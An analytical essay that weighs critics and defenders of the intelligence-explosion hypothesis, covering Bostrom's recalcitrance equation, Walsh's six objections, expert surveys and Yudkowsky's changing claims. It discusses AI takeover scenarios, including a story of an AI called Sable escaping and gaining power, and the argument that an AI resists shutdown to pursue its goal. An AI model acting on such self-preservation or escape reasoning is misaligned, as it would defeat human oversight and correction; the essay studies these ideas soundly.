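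His most original example is a compiler, a program that translates code written by people into instructions a computer can run. A programmer writes a better compiler and translates it with the old one. The new compiler produces fast programs but is itself slow, because the old compiler translated it. So the programmer has the new compiler translate its own code, which makes it fast too. Repeating this step makes it no faster, because the same code produces an identical program.

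The example shows that a program can improve itself once and then stop. But a compiler only translates the code it receives, while the case for an explosion is about systems that write new code. Those systems now exist, and the compiler example can't show whether their improvements lead to larger ones.

Chiang does consider running a human-level AI faster. He argues that an average programmer who wrote a thousand lines a day for a century could almost write the 45 million lines of Windows XP, but might never make the breakthrough needed for a smarter AI. He expects more from a large community. Only one person in several thousand can get a doctorate in physics, so he thinks a project might have to create several thousand human-level AIs to get one physicist, and perhaps eight billion to match humanity's rate of innovation.

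This overlooks what Bostrom says about copying. Companies must recruit from a large population because they can't duplicate their best scientist. A project with one AI as good as a physicist could run a thousand copies of it without also creating mediocre AIs. The copies might share the same blind spots, and Chiang is right that most big advances in DNA research after 1953 came from people other than Watson and Crick. That is a reason to want varied AIs, but it doesn't show that a project would need billions of them.

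He also says an explosion implies "essentially no limit" to how far a general-purpose mind can be optimised. Bostrom expects growth to stop near physical limits at the latest, so this is a straw man if it is meant to describe his view.

Chiang says he hasn't proved an intelligence explosion impossible. He asks what would justify believing in one, and he shows that Good's paragraph doesn't. But his third paragraph mentions three later books, and a reader may wrongly assume that the rest of the essay addresses them.

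### Kelly on the graph and the laboratory

Kelly criticises a graph that puts all minds on a single line, and Bostrom's book does contain that graph. He argues that intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator already does arithmetic far better than people. So he thinks "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning.

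Bostrom had said in an endnote that he drew intelligence as one-dimensional for simplicity. The objection still matters, because his equation needs some quantity to grow. But that quantity, I, could be ability at AI research rather than intelligence in general. An AI could then be worse than a squirrel at finding acorns and still start an explosion.

Kelly also says that belief in a self-improving AI rests on the idea that intelligence is infinite. Bostrom's argument needs only a limit well above human level. Kelly does ask why humans couldn't already be at the maximum, and that possibility would answer Bostrom's argument if Kelly had evidence for it. Later he lists minds that might be superior to ours in some way, including one capable of recursive self-improvement, which can create a greater mind that can create a greater one still.

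Of the five, only Kelly reports putting his objection to someone he was criticising. He asked Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. Kurzweil replied that intelligence rises by levels, each of which takes an exponential improvement in computation and algorithms. Kelly understandably took this as almost the opposite of an explosion, since exponentially growing effort raises intelligence only one level at a time. But as with chess ratings, nobody knows how much more a machine could do at each new level.

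Kelly's best objection is to what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider. Experiments on cells take days or months to produce results, and more thinking can't speed them up. He says that inventing new kinds of minds will take experiments too.

In Bostrom's terms, this is a reason for high recalcitrance. It counts strongly against a takeoff in hours but less against one lasting several years, since an AI researcher can run many experiments on a computer. Yudkowsky had discussed slow experiments at length in 2013, but Kelly doesn't mention that discussion.

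Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on a technology policy blog, found his argument unconvincing. It said that machines would almost certainly surpass people eventually, but that the Singularity wasn't imminent. Mitchell (2019), a computer scientist, was closer to Kelly. She wrote that talk of aligning a superintelligence would remain science fiction without more insight into what intelligence is. Her objection to the concept doesn't depend on how fast machines improve.

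Critics who name Bostrom's book can still misdescribe it. In a talk called "Superintelligence", the programmer Maciej Cegłowski said that Bostrom presents an intelligence explosion as inevitable given modest assumptions, but the book says that a slow takeoff can't be excluded.

### Brooks and the surprise that may not come

Brooks cites neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky, and his direct attack on the Singularity is weak. He compares it to a religion whose followers expect salvation in 2029, according to a prophet he doesn't name. The prophet is presumably Kurzweil, but Kurzweil's date for the Singularity is 2045. In the message to Kelly, Kurzweil gives 2029 as the date for a more modest development, machines comparable to the human neocortex.

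Brooks gives a good example of how trends end. The storage on a $400 iPod doubled every year from 2003 to 2007, from 10 gigabytes to 160. At that rate it would have reached 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPod then had 128. Once people could carry all their music, they stopped paying for more space. The example shows why anyone extending a trend should know what is driving it, but Bostrom's argument mostly doesn't depend on extending trends.

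Brooks also pointed out that no program in 2017 could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. He used this to show how far away self-improving AI was, but the comparison no longer supports that point.

Of Brooks's objections, the one headed "Hollywood scenarios" is the one that would hurt Bostrom's argument. Brooks thinks people who fear AI imagine a superintelligence arriving in today's world, just as film-makers add one invention and leave everything else unchanged. In *Bicentennial Man*, a family with a humanoid robot butler still reads a printed newspaper, and in *Blade Runner*, a detective calls an android from a pay phone. Brooks argues that less intelligent machines will exist long before a dangerous one, and that people will have changed their world in response to them.

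Bostrom relies on surprise in several places, including the missing insight, the unnoticed progress of general reasoning and the surge of investment after a startling success. If many slightly weaker machines come first, much of this surprise disappears. Projects will already have used the easily available data and spare computers, and the leader's rivals will have capable AI of their own. Progress might still speed up worldwide, but one project would find it harder to take over.

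So Brooks has denied premises that Bostrom needs. He does little to show that they are false, because unimaginative films aren't evidence of how AI will develop. He also undermines his denial by allowing for something close to Bostrom's missing insight. In his section on exponentials, he describes deep learning as an isolated event that nobody saw coming, and says other neglected ideas might suddenly produce "a rapid step increase in performance".

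Capable language models have arrived gradually, which so far supports Brooks's view, but this doesn't tell us how fast they will improve once they do most of the research.

His remaining evidence concerns hardware. Factories still use control systems modelled on 1960s relays, and the US Air Force still flies bombers built in that decade. Reliance on such old equipment makes it harder for an AI to turn ability into physical power quickly, which Yudkowsky's scenario requires, but it does little to slow software research.

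### Walsh's six arguments and Bostrom's equation

Of the five essays, Walsh's engages most closely with self-improvement. He expected superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years and doubted only that runaway self-improvement would follow. He also doesn't mistake exponential growth for growth to infinity. But the Bostrom passage he quotes comes from a 2002 article, and he cites Bostrom's 2014 book only for predicting a singularity and an existential threat.

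Two of his arguments contradict something in Bostrom's equation, in which progress equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance.

In his meta-intelligence argument, Walsh says that being good at a task is different from being good at getting better at it. He gives the example of deep learning, which had greatly improved speech recognition, although recognising speech didn't help anyone improve deep learning. He adds that people find it much easier to learn a skill than to learn how to learn.

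Walsh's objection applies to the top of the fraction. In Box 4, Bostrom assumes that the system's contribution to its own improvement equals its intelligence. That assumption needed defending, because if the system became better at everything except AI research, its contribution would stay flat, and with constant recalcitrance its intelligence would grow linearly instead of exponentially.

His evidence from 2016 is out of date, because skill at writing software turned out to help with AI research. Salvaggio describes a report on Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they used to in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with code. On those figures, AI added 0.8 years of progress in a year. METR called the estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic redacted the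 most useful evidence for it. Speeding up research also does not mean that AI is already doing most of it.

**Diminishing returns.** Walsh points out that if each generation of AI improves by half as much as the last, the system never exceeds twice its original intelligence. He also borrows the complexity brake from Allen and Greaves, who used it to dispute a predicted date for the singularity. Walsh applies it to the speed of self-improvement instead, which makes it a claim that recalcitrance rises.

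Bostrom accepted that recalcitrance might rise, so the outcome depends on how steeply it rises. Walsh's example assumes a ceiling at twice the starting level, but he gives no reason to expect one there. Naam does specify the steepness in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, where he models the difficulty of designing a mind as rising with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design one 40% better than itself, which could design one 19% better, and so on, up to a limit of twice the first AI's intelligence.

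Those figures follow if every AI gets the same amount of time as the human team had and starts its design from scratch. Designing an AI of intelligence 2 takes 2², or 4, units of work, which the team did with an intelligence of 1. The AI works twice as well, so it does 8 units in the same time, enough to design an AI of intelligence √8, or about 2.83. Progress stops at an intelligence of 4, because an AI at that level can do 16 units of work, which is only enough to design another AI of intelligence 4.

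But AI developers don't throw away their code and methods before each new model. If the AI keeps the 4 units already done and adds its own 8, it reaches √12, or 3.46. The two assumptions soon lead to very different results:

| AI system | Intelligence if each design starts from nothing | Intelligence if each design builds on the last |
|---|---|---|
| Built by the human team | 2 | 2 |
| Next | 2.83 | 3.46 |
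| Next | 3.36 | 5.09 |
| Next | 3.67 | 6.80 |
| In the long run | Never above 4 | Rises by nearly 2 each time |

The ceiling disappears, but growth is still only linear, as it was in Benthall's equation. A thousandfold increase over the first AI would take about a thousand times as long as the team took to build it. Naam's objection would therefore refute Bostrom's forecast if difficulty rose with the square, but he gets the square from an analogy, not from measurements of AI research. If difficulty rose with the power of 1.5 instead, growth would still accelerate, though more slowly than an exponential.

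Walsh's other four arguments do less damage:

- **The fast-thinking dog.** However quickly a dog thinks, it won't play chess. True, but Bostrom weights effort by its quality, and his takeoff starts with a machine that can already do what people do.
- **Anthropocentrism.** Walsh sees no reason for human intelligence to be a tipping point. It matters to Bostrom because people are the ones doing AI research, so a machine that matches them at it can take over their work. Walsh replies that such a machine might still not be clever enough to set off a runaway, which brings the argument back to recalcitrance.
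- **Limits of intelligence.** Physics limits every machine, and Walsh admits there is no reason to think people are near the limit. He sees equally little reason to think it lies far above us. Like Thorstad, he doesn't show that it is close.
- **Computational complexity.** Some problems grow so quickly that exponentially better computers barely help. If a search takes 2^n steps, doubling the computer's speed raises n by one. That would stop an explosion if improving AI were such a problem, but Walsh concedes that AI often gets good results from shortcuts on problems that are intractable in the worst case.

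He did get replies. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) matched all six arguments with passages from his own 2015 paper, which had made similar points but also considered evidence on the other side. Yampolskiy leaned towards thinking a singularity would happen. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) answered the argument from limits with Bostrom's claim that an AI might think a million times faster than a person. That shows an AI could surpass us in speed, but according to the dog argument, speed isn't enough. The review answered the dog argument with Kaj Sotala's suggestion that an AI could also have better mental representations, which is the right kind of answer because it concerns the quality of thinking.

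### The machine learning critique in 2026

Some recent essays still start from Good's 1965 account. Salvaggio opens with Good's paragraph but leaves out the proviso, then turns to Yudkowsky, whom he credits with popularising the term "recursive self-improvement". In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) describes an explosion of Good's type in which AI becomes godlike almost instantly after reaching some threshold. Good did not say how fast the explosion would be, and Bostrom's moderate takeoff could last years. Smith says that almost every discussion of AI safety he comes across centres on a near-instant explosion, so his description may fit what he has read.

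Machine learning researchers have a more precise case. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a review of the technical literature, finds that the sceptics have some of the field's strongest formal results and combines their position into three claims:

1. A model that trains on its own output, with no outside signal, gets worse instead of exploding.
2. Even with an outside signal, computing power and physical constraints may rule out growth faster than exponential.
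3. Current systems lack the abilities most likely to drive a takeoff, such as choosing which problems are worth working on.

The result about self-training is a serious problem for the idea that an isolated AI could reach superintelligence by thinking alone. Bostrom's argument didn't depend on that idea, since his AI could read the internet and use more computers. Ruling out faster-than-exponential growth would remove the hyperbola in Box 4, but a system that doubled every month would still have a moderate takeoff.

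Only the third claim could stop Bostrom's argument, because there is no crossover while people have to supply the research taste. It is also the easiest for events to overturn, since it describes current systems. The review mentions a first attempt to define taste formally, in which a task is interesting if working on it is likely to help a system find shorter descriptions of what it knows. Researchers could turn a definition like that into a test and train models to pass it.

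According to the review *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, none of the sceptics' results limits what AI could do by improving itself within bounds while people direct it. The review suggests this is roughly what the leading companies already do.

*Lossy self-improvement*, from the machine learning newsletter *Interconnects*, also takes its opponents' writing seriously. It quotes a technical passage on seed AI, according to which true recursive self-improvement begins only after a system has considerable general intelligence. The article finds it reasonable to think that today's models have reached the start of that process, then looks for the assumptions behind the step from there to an explosion. Naam (2026) also returned to the subject in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, which, according to Smith's summary, argues that an explosion isn't imminent.

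### What had academics objected to before Thorstad?

Thorstad says existing responses to the singularity hypothesis are often of two kinds. Some question whether general intelligence is a coherent idea or applies to machines, and others deny that AI will reach human level any time soon. He presents his own focus on growth as a different reason to doubt the hypothesis.

His examples fit the description. He cites Nunn, Heylighen and Prinz for doubts about general intelligence, all from 2012, when the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* devoted a special issue to the singularity after Chalmers's article. He cites Dreyfus (2012), Plotnitsky (2012), Landgrebe and Smith (2022) and Lucas (1964) for doubts about human-level AI. Lucas can't have been responding to Good's 1965 paper, so his objection is to machine intelligence in general.

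But other critics did address growth. Thorstad himself cites Theodore Modis, who warned in a chapter of the 2012 volume *Singularity Hypotheses* that fast growth tends to flatten out. Walsh argued from diminishing returns in 2016, and Benthall posted his equation for rising recalcitrance online in 2017. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists further work between 2015 and 2023 on diminishing returns and other limits to self-improvement, much of it by Yampolskiy and co-authors.

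Thorstad wrote "often", so these examples don't contradict him. He is right about many of the philosophers. He added a sustained examination of Chalmers's and Bostrom's reasons for expecting growth to last, and none of the five essays in the table includes one.

### What did AI researchers believe?

Markoff (2016) reported in *The New York Times* that most AI researchers still discounted the idea of an intelligence explosion. Thorstad, who cites five surveys, says a "nontrivial minority" endorse the singularity hypothesis. The two statements are compatible, but we can't tell from either which version the researchers had in mind.

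The survey figures Thorstad gives are about a different question, when human-level AI will arrive. In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median researcher gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years and a 90% chance within 100. In a survey of highly cited AI researchers by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, the median answers were 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. Grace's team got somewhat different answers when it framed the question differently.

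Walsh's example shows why these numbers shouldn't be read as support for an explosion. His own forecast was about as early as the median, but he thought runaway growth improbable. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asks researchers about the automation of AI research itself, its risks and what might reduce them, which is closer to the disputed question. It treats Bostrom and Yudkowsky, not Good or Kurzweil, as the early theorists, and Chollet as the representative critic.

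## Did safety writers misstate their critics or change their own claims?

In his 2017 reply to Chollet, which MIRI published, Yudkowsky wrote that anyone trying to find out whether an intelligence explosion is likely should consider the best arguments on all sides, not the most popular ones. Several of the critics' essays don't do this, and safety writers often didn't either. They answered many sceptics who doubted that AI was dangerous or near, but far fewer who doubted that it would improve explosively.

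### Did the media misrepresent Bostrom?

In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the journal *Futures*, Brundage (2015) complained that "mischaracterizations of [Bostrom's] ideas and those of his endorsers abound in the media". He had in mind opinion pieces that tried to debunk Elon Musk and Bill Gates by pointing to the limits of existing AI. Such pieces often miss a key point of the book, which is that making a highly intelligent system safe could take so long that research should start now, even if the system is decades away.

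Brundage cites two articles, one by Derrick Harris on the technology site Gigaom and one in *Business Insider* that listed seven reasons why Musk was wrong. *When Data Becomes Dangerous* (Low, 2014) reposts Harris's article, which only partly fits the charge. Harris does argue from the limits of current AI. He says that even teaching a computer to recognise dog breeds takes hard manual work, and he thinks supremely intelligent computers are unlikely "in the foreseeable future". He doesn't consider whether the safety work might take just as long.

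Harris missed Bostrom's point, but he can't have mischaracterised the argument, because he never describes it. He calls Bostrom's book "forthcoming" and is answering two tweets by Musk, which he quotes. He comes closest to distortion when he says Musk fears that people will become subservient to computers, when Musk had compared the danger of AI to that of nuclear weapons. Harris also grants that people could build a superintelligence if they set out to, and most of his article is about privacy.

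A 2017 Scientific American column by the sceptic Michael Shermer is a better example. Shermer says that AI doomsday scenarios often rest on a false analogy between natural and artificial intelligence, and he quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's complaint that they project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists called Shermer's argument "a jumble of misconstrued ideas". The argument is certainly wrong as a description of Bostrom's view. Bostrom thinks that an AI could have almost any final goal, and that staying switched on and acquiring resources would help it achieve nearly all of them. An AI whose only goal was to count blades of grass could be dangerous without any urge to dominate.

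These articles say little about how fast AI would improve. Brundage addresses that question, and he cites better sceptics than the ones he complains about. He cites Hanson on the spread of innovation, Grace on the weak link between funding and progress, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suspected that AI might hit a wall because the complexity of the problem grows exponentially. Bengio thought the same limit might explain why whales and elephants, which have bigger brains than ours, aren't superintelligent. Computers might then become as smart as people, with quicker access to knowledge, but no smarter. Bengio called this a hypothesis, and he has since warned about an intelligence explosion himself. In 2015, however, it directly challenged Bostrom's account of recalcitrance, and Brundage reported it fairly in a review that praised Bostrom's book.

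### Russell's catalogue of objections

The best-known collection of replies to sceptics is the sixth chapter of *Human Compatible* (2019), by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who wrote the leading textbook on AI. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) quotes the chapter's conclusion that there may be reasonable objections to the view that badly designed superintelligent machines are a serious risk, but that Russell has "yet to see such an objection".

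Russell adapted the chapter for the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* as *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. The article begins with arguments that he says hardly merit refutation. One is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. Another is that intelligence can't be infinite, because no physical quantity is. He says well-known AI researchers made these arguments but doesn't name the researchers, so readers can't check whether he left out any qualifications they made.

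Russell does name the people behind the more serious objections, and usually quotes them. He has a good answer to Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" has no meaning. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, so by Kelly's reasoning people aren't smarter than chimpanzees, but people still have power over them. However, Russell doesn't mention Kelly's best objection, which was that research has to wait for experiments, however clever the researcher is.

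Russell is also persuasive about goals. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, said AIs would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. Russell replies that a machine with almost any objective has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the objective once it is off. He makes the same reply to Pinker's remark about alpha males.

Five years earlier, MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014) treated an earlier version of Pinker's remark more generously. In that version, Pinker says that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence", and the reply credits him with agreeing with Bostrom that intelligence and goals are separate. Pinker had accepted one of Bostrom's two premises about goals and overlooked the other, and Russell's article mentions only the one he overlooked.

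Russell's account of a Stanford report is less accurate. In a passage about films and novels, a panel of researchers wrote that "there is no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". Russell quotes the sentence correctly, but then says this was the first time, to his knowledge, that serious AI researchers had publicly held that "human-level or superhuman AI is impossible". He compares the panel to cancer biologists who admit they always knew there would be no cure.

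AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)* (2016) doesn't say that human-level AI is impossible. Russell dropped the word "probably" from its sentence about a race of robots and applied the claim to AI in general. Brooks, who was on the panel, thinks human-level AI is very far off, but he wrote elsewhere that it is "of course" possible in principle and that he would never have gone into the field if he hadn't believed that.

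Russell is right that the panel gave no argument for its sentence, which does express doubt about superhuman machines. But he also suspects that the panel's main motive was tribalism. Later in the same article, he criticises Oren Etzioni, a member of the panel, for arguing ad hominem when Etzioni attributed other people's worries about AI to fear and ignorance.

Russell separates doubts about possibility from doubts about timing when he discusses Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answers that people would start work at once if they saw an asteroid due to hit Earth in fifty years. But he loses this distinction by the end of the article, where he complains that sceptics haven't even tried to explain why superintelligent AI will never be developed. Brooks and Ng had no need to explain that, because they were arguing about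 when it would be developed.

Doubts about speed don't appear in the article at all. By 2019, Russell could have chosen from Hanson's review, Walsh's six arguments and Chollet's essay. He could also have used a series of posts from Princeton's CITP, a technology policy centre, which attacked Good's word "unquestionably" with an argument from computational complexity. Chess programs gain rating points only with the logarithm of their computing power. If designing minds is like that, then

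dI/dt = k·log(I)

and intelligence grows roughly as T·log(T), where T is time. A machine with an intelligence of 1,000 would improve only three times as fast as one with an intelligence of 10. The argument depends on the choice of scale, as all arguments from chess ratings do, and the post says nobody can know whether designing machines is like chess. It is still a much better objection than the one about calculators.

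In Russell's defence, he wasn't trying to show that an explosion would happen. Slate Star Codex notes that he argues for "a much weaker proposition" than the ones Bostrom focuses on, and doesn't assume a very fast takeoff. His argument needs only machines that eventually become smarter than people while pursuing the wrong objective, so he could leave out Hanson and Walsh. But a writer who says he has seen no reasonable objection to the risk should have mentioned speed, because it affects how much time people would have to notice and correct a wrong objective. Anyone who cites the chapter as an answer to sceptics of the explosion is using it for something Russell didn't attempt.

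### What did Etzioni's survey show?

Three years before that chapter came out, Russell argued with Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, about what experts believe. Etzioni thought Bostrom had done much to cause alarming headlines. Bostrom's figures on when human-level AI would arrive came from surveys, so Etzioni ran his own and reported the results in *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. He asked 193 fellows of the field's main professional association when they expected superintelligence, and 80 replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% said never. He concluded that for 92.5% of respondents, superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

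The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni's survey hadn't asked about a threat. That is correct, so the survey doesn't support his headline. They pointed out that Russell had answered "more than 25 years", and that the same numbers would support a headline saying 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. They also quoted Bostrom as writing that "it is no part of the argument in this book" that a big breakthrough is close.

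The survey that Bostrom had run with the philosopher Vincent Müller did ask about harm. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, questioned four groups, one of which was the hundred most cited living AI researchers. Etzioni had mentioned a philosophy conference and a Greek professional association, but not this group, the one most like his own. Here are the two side by side:

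| | Müller and Bostrom's most-cited group | Etzioni's fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 29 of 100 | 80 of 193 |
| When? | Median: even odds of human-level AI by 2050 | 75% expect superintelligence at some point, mostly after more than 25 years |
| Chance that the effect is bad or extremely bad | 21% on average | No question |
| Chance of superintelligence within 2 years of human-level AI | Median 5% | No question |
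| Chance within 30 years of human-level AI | Median 50% | No question |

Dafoe and Russell describe the group as "the top 100 most cited AI researchers" and don't say that only 29 of them replied. Etzioni had a larger sample and a higher response rate. His suspicion of the other groups surveyed was also reasonable, since Müller and Bostrom themselves report that 115 of the 170 replies came from people who had attended conferences one of them organised.

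Dafoe and Russell also make Etzioni's position sound cruder than it was. They object that pointing to long-term risks isn't the same as calling superintelligence "imminent", a word Etzioni's article doesn't use. They say that by his logic people should ignore climate change, but he lists the potential risk of superintelligence among the "valid concerns" about AI. In the body of the article, he denied that superintelligence was on the foreseeable horizon. Dafoe and Russell do concede, in one short sentence, that he had acknowledged the challenges.

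Etzioni behaved worse by quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. In a published response, he apologised and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He didn't explain how asking experts when superintelligence would arrive could show whether they thought it was dangerous.

Both sides overlooked the survey figures that bear most directly on an intelligence explosion. The most cited researchers gave a median probability of 5% to reaching superintelligence within two years of human-level AI, and 50% to reaching it within 30 years. Müller and Bostrom conclude that experts give "a low probability for a fast takeoff". These estimates are hard to reconcile with Bostrom's view that a fast or moderate takeoff looks more likely than a slow one. Twenty-nine replies can't settle the question, and these researchers had no experience of AI systems that do AI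 research, but Bostrom's opponents could still have cited his survey as expert support.

### Who holds a coherent opposing view?

In a 2023 interview on the podcast *Bankless*, Yudkowsky said that Paul Christiano was the person who disagreed with him and held a coherent technical view. A reader of the transcript objected that this overlooked Chollet, who had built Keras and designed the ARC tests.

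Christiano was a good choice because he shares many of Yudkowsky's worries about AI and had argued with him at length about the speed of takeoff. His forecast is precise and contradicts Yudkowsky's. He expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, so people would see the acceleration coming.

The reader had accused Yudkowsky of not engaging with opposing views, but partly withdrew the accusation when somebody pointed to Yudkowsky's 2017 reply to Chollet. Yudkowsky answered that he had easily defeated Chollet's argument from the no-free-lunch theorem, and that treating Chollet as his leading opponent would be attacking a straw man. The reader responded that nobody had asked him to rank his opponents, and that the complaint was about his treating a very different view as incoherent.

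Yudkowsky was right about the theorem, and building a popular software library doesn't make anyone right about growth. But he was judging Chollet by an argument Chollet had already given up. Chollet had corrected his use of the theorem in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, four years before the interview, and the reader recommended that paper. It defines intelligence and proposes a way to test for it, which is a coherent technical view whether or not it is correct. Taken literally, the remark also excludes Hanson, although Yudkowsky had treated Hanson's position in his 2013 report as coherent enough to need a careful answer.

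### How Yudkowsky's claim changed

Critics of Yudkowsky have to decide which version of his views to criticise. "Staring into the Singularity", which he wrote in 1996 as a teenager, opens with an earlier form of the 2013 report's calculation about AIs that design their own computers. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years instead of 18 months, so speed becomes infinite after four years instead of three. He estimated that computers would match the brain's raw processing power in 2021, and he hoped to get there sooner.

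By 2013 Yudkowsky was calling the calculation naive. He expected better algorithms to matter more than faster chips, and he no longer gave a date. He had also come to think that a superintelligence would probably be disastrous unless someone worked out how to give it the right goals.

Yudkowsky revised his claims honestly. He listed the essay as obsolete on his website and disowned what he had written in 2001 and earlier. He gave up the date long before 2021, so he wasn't abandoning a forecast that had already failed. The 2013 report also presents the speed of an explosion as a question for research, and Yudkowsky titled its last chapter "An Open Problem".

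A sceptic could still object that Yudkowsky kept believing in an intelligence explosion after replacing his main argument for it, which was based on faster hardware, with one based on better algorithms. This can be reasonable, since several arguments may support a true conclusion. But someone who gives up an argument should normally become less confident until its replacement has been shown to hold, and Yudkowsky said he hadn't yet done the calculations for the new one.

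In his 2017 reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky changed the subject somewhat. He said he would now talk about "capability gain", meaning how the power of a cognitive system grows with more resources and further improvement by anyone. Recursive self-improvement was "only one input" into that. He made the change because Go programs had just improved extremely fast, and none of them was anything like a seed AI.

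The new claim is harder to refute. A proof that self-improving systems always run out of easy improvements would have answered much of the 2013 report, but it would not rule out an AI becoming far more capable because a company trained it on more computers. Yudkowsky said that many of Chollet's questions about self-improvement also applied to capability gain, and he responded to Chollet's essay passage by passage, so he did not use the change to evade the essay by dismissing it as out of date.

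*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, goes further in the same direction. The book says that AIs may build smarter AIs, but it argues at much greater length that companies can't reliably train AI to have the goals they want, and that people would lose to a much smarter machine with different goals. In its central story, an AI called Sable escapes and gains a great deal of power before it makes itself much more intelligent.

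Refuting the intelligence explosion would weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's book but wouldn't refute it. They argue that engineers have to get an AI's goals right before it can defeat humanity, because they won't get another chance afterwards. How hard this is depends partly on how quickly AI improves. Engineers can study many small failures first if each system is only slightly stronger than the last, but what they learned from weaker systems may no longer apply if ability increases sharply within weeks. The book's conclusion is also far more confident than any claim about growth in the 2013 report. Needing fewer premises can justify more confidence, but only if the remaining premises are well supported. Those premises don't include the growth curves that Yudkowsky asked economists for in 2013.

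### When may a critic attack the older version?

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named a dishonest kind of retreat the "motte and bailey", after a type of castle. Someone makes a bold claim, falls back on a modest one when challenged, and returns to the bold one when the challenger has left. Retreating under criticism isn't dishonest if the writer admits the change and stops drawing the old conclusions. Yudkowsky acknowledged such a change in 2013, when he told his readers that Hanson had persuaded him to take a worldwide explosion more seriously.

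By that standard, the strong and weak hypotheses in *Rebooting the Singularity* are not a trick. Davidson and his co-author introduced the distinction in answer to Thorstad, but they labelled both versions and defended both. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* even makes the strong version easier to attack, because it adds the condition that the time for each round of improvement must shrink towards zero. To justify his suspicion, Thorstad would need to show that a writer used the weak version to answer him and then predicted the vast, sudden powers that only the strong version supports.

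Critics may fairly attack an older version of an argument if its author still relies on it. Bostrom hadn't withdrawn his fourth chapter when Thorstad criticised it, and Yudkowsky was still sending readers to his 2013 report in 2017, so it was reasonable to criticise both. Yudkowsky no longer relies on his 1996 essay, so refuting it doesn't count against his later arguments. A critic could still use it to judge his record as a forecaster, or to answer someone who repeats its calculation today.

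Chollet's 2017 essay attacked the idea of a seed AI, a term from 1998. That was fair too, because Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's report still described a machine that takes over its own improvement. A critic of Yudkowsky's current view would also have to explain why AI couldn't become far more capable than people through ordinary training, with human engineers in charge throughout.

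## Which claims did neither side contest?

Critics rarely asked whether an AI would cross the human range of ability quickly, whether unused data and hardware would be available to it, or how much a thousand copies of it could get done. Safety writers had little answer to the objection that intelligence has no unit of measurement, and only a partial answer to the objection that thinking can't replace new data.

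A search of the critics' papers and essays, the reading group on Bostrom's book, AI Impacts, LessWrong and related forums found some objection to each of these claims. But several of the best objections came from people who shared the author's worries, and the author's opponents didn't take them up. The search didn't cover psychology or biology journals, which may contain earlier objections.

### How wide is the human range?

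Yudkowsky's 2008 post *My Childhood Role Model* draws two scales of intelligence. The everyday scale runs from the village idiot to Einstein. On the scale he prefers, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left end, and the line continues far to the right. Bostrom's warning that an AI might cross the human range in a month depends on the second scale.

The prospect of getting almost no warning depends heavily on the claim that the range of human ability is narrow. If the range is wide, people will spend years working with machines at every level of human ability before they meet one that is beyond it.

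Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, checked the claim against games. Chess programs took about four decades to get from beating beginners to beating Kasparov, and backgammon programs took about two. Go and poker looked similar, and translation and driving also seemed to be improving gradually. The clearest exceptions were easy or narrow problems such as arithmetic. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, by the research group AI Impacts, estimates that chess programs took around 49 years to cross that range. AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* also lists pages on draughts, StarCraft and diagnosing diabetic eye disease.

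Grace gave a reason why general AI might improve faster than chess programs did. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 rating points from each doubling of hardware, while by her very rough estimate a human brain would gain about 300 from a doubling in size. An early program rated 800 was about 2,050 points below Kasparov's peak. At the programs' rate, closing that gap takes 34 to 68 doublings, or about 50 to 100 years if hardware doubles every 18 months. At the brain's rate, it takes about seven doublings, or roughly ten years.

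A reader of Grace's post raised a better objection. Kasparov was talented, but unlike a beginner, he had also trained at chess for most of his life. So the four decades might mostly reflect the effect of training on one game, and be weak evidence of how much a dull mind differs from a brilliant one.

Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) tried to reconcile Grace's data with Yudkowsky's picture, which its author had found convincing. One suggestion was that the human range really is enormous. Suppose a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI that starts at zero and gains four points a year matches the chimpanzee after five years, the village idiot after twelve and a half, and Einstein after 50, so it spends three-quarters of that time inside the human range.

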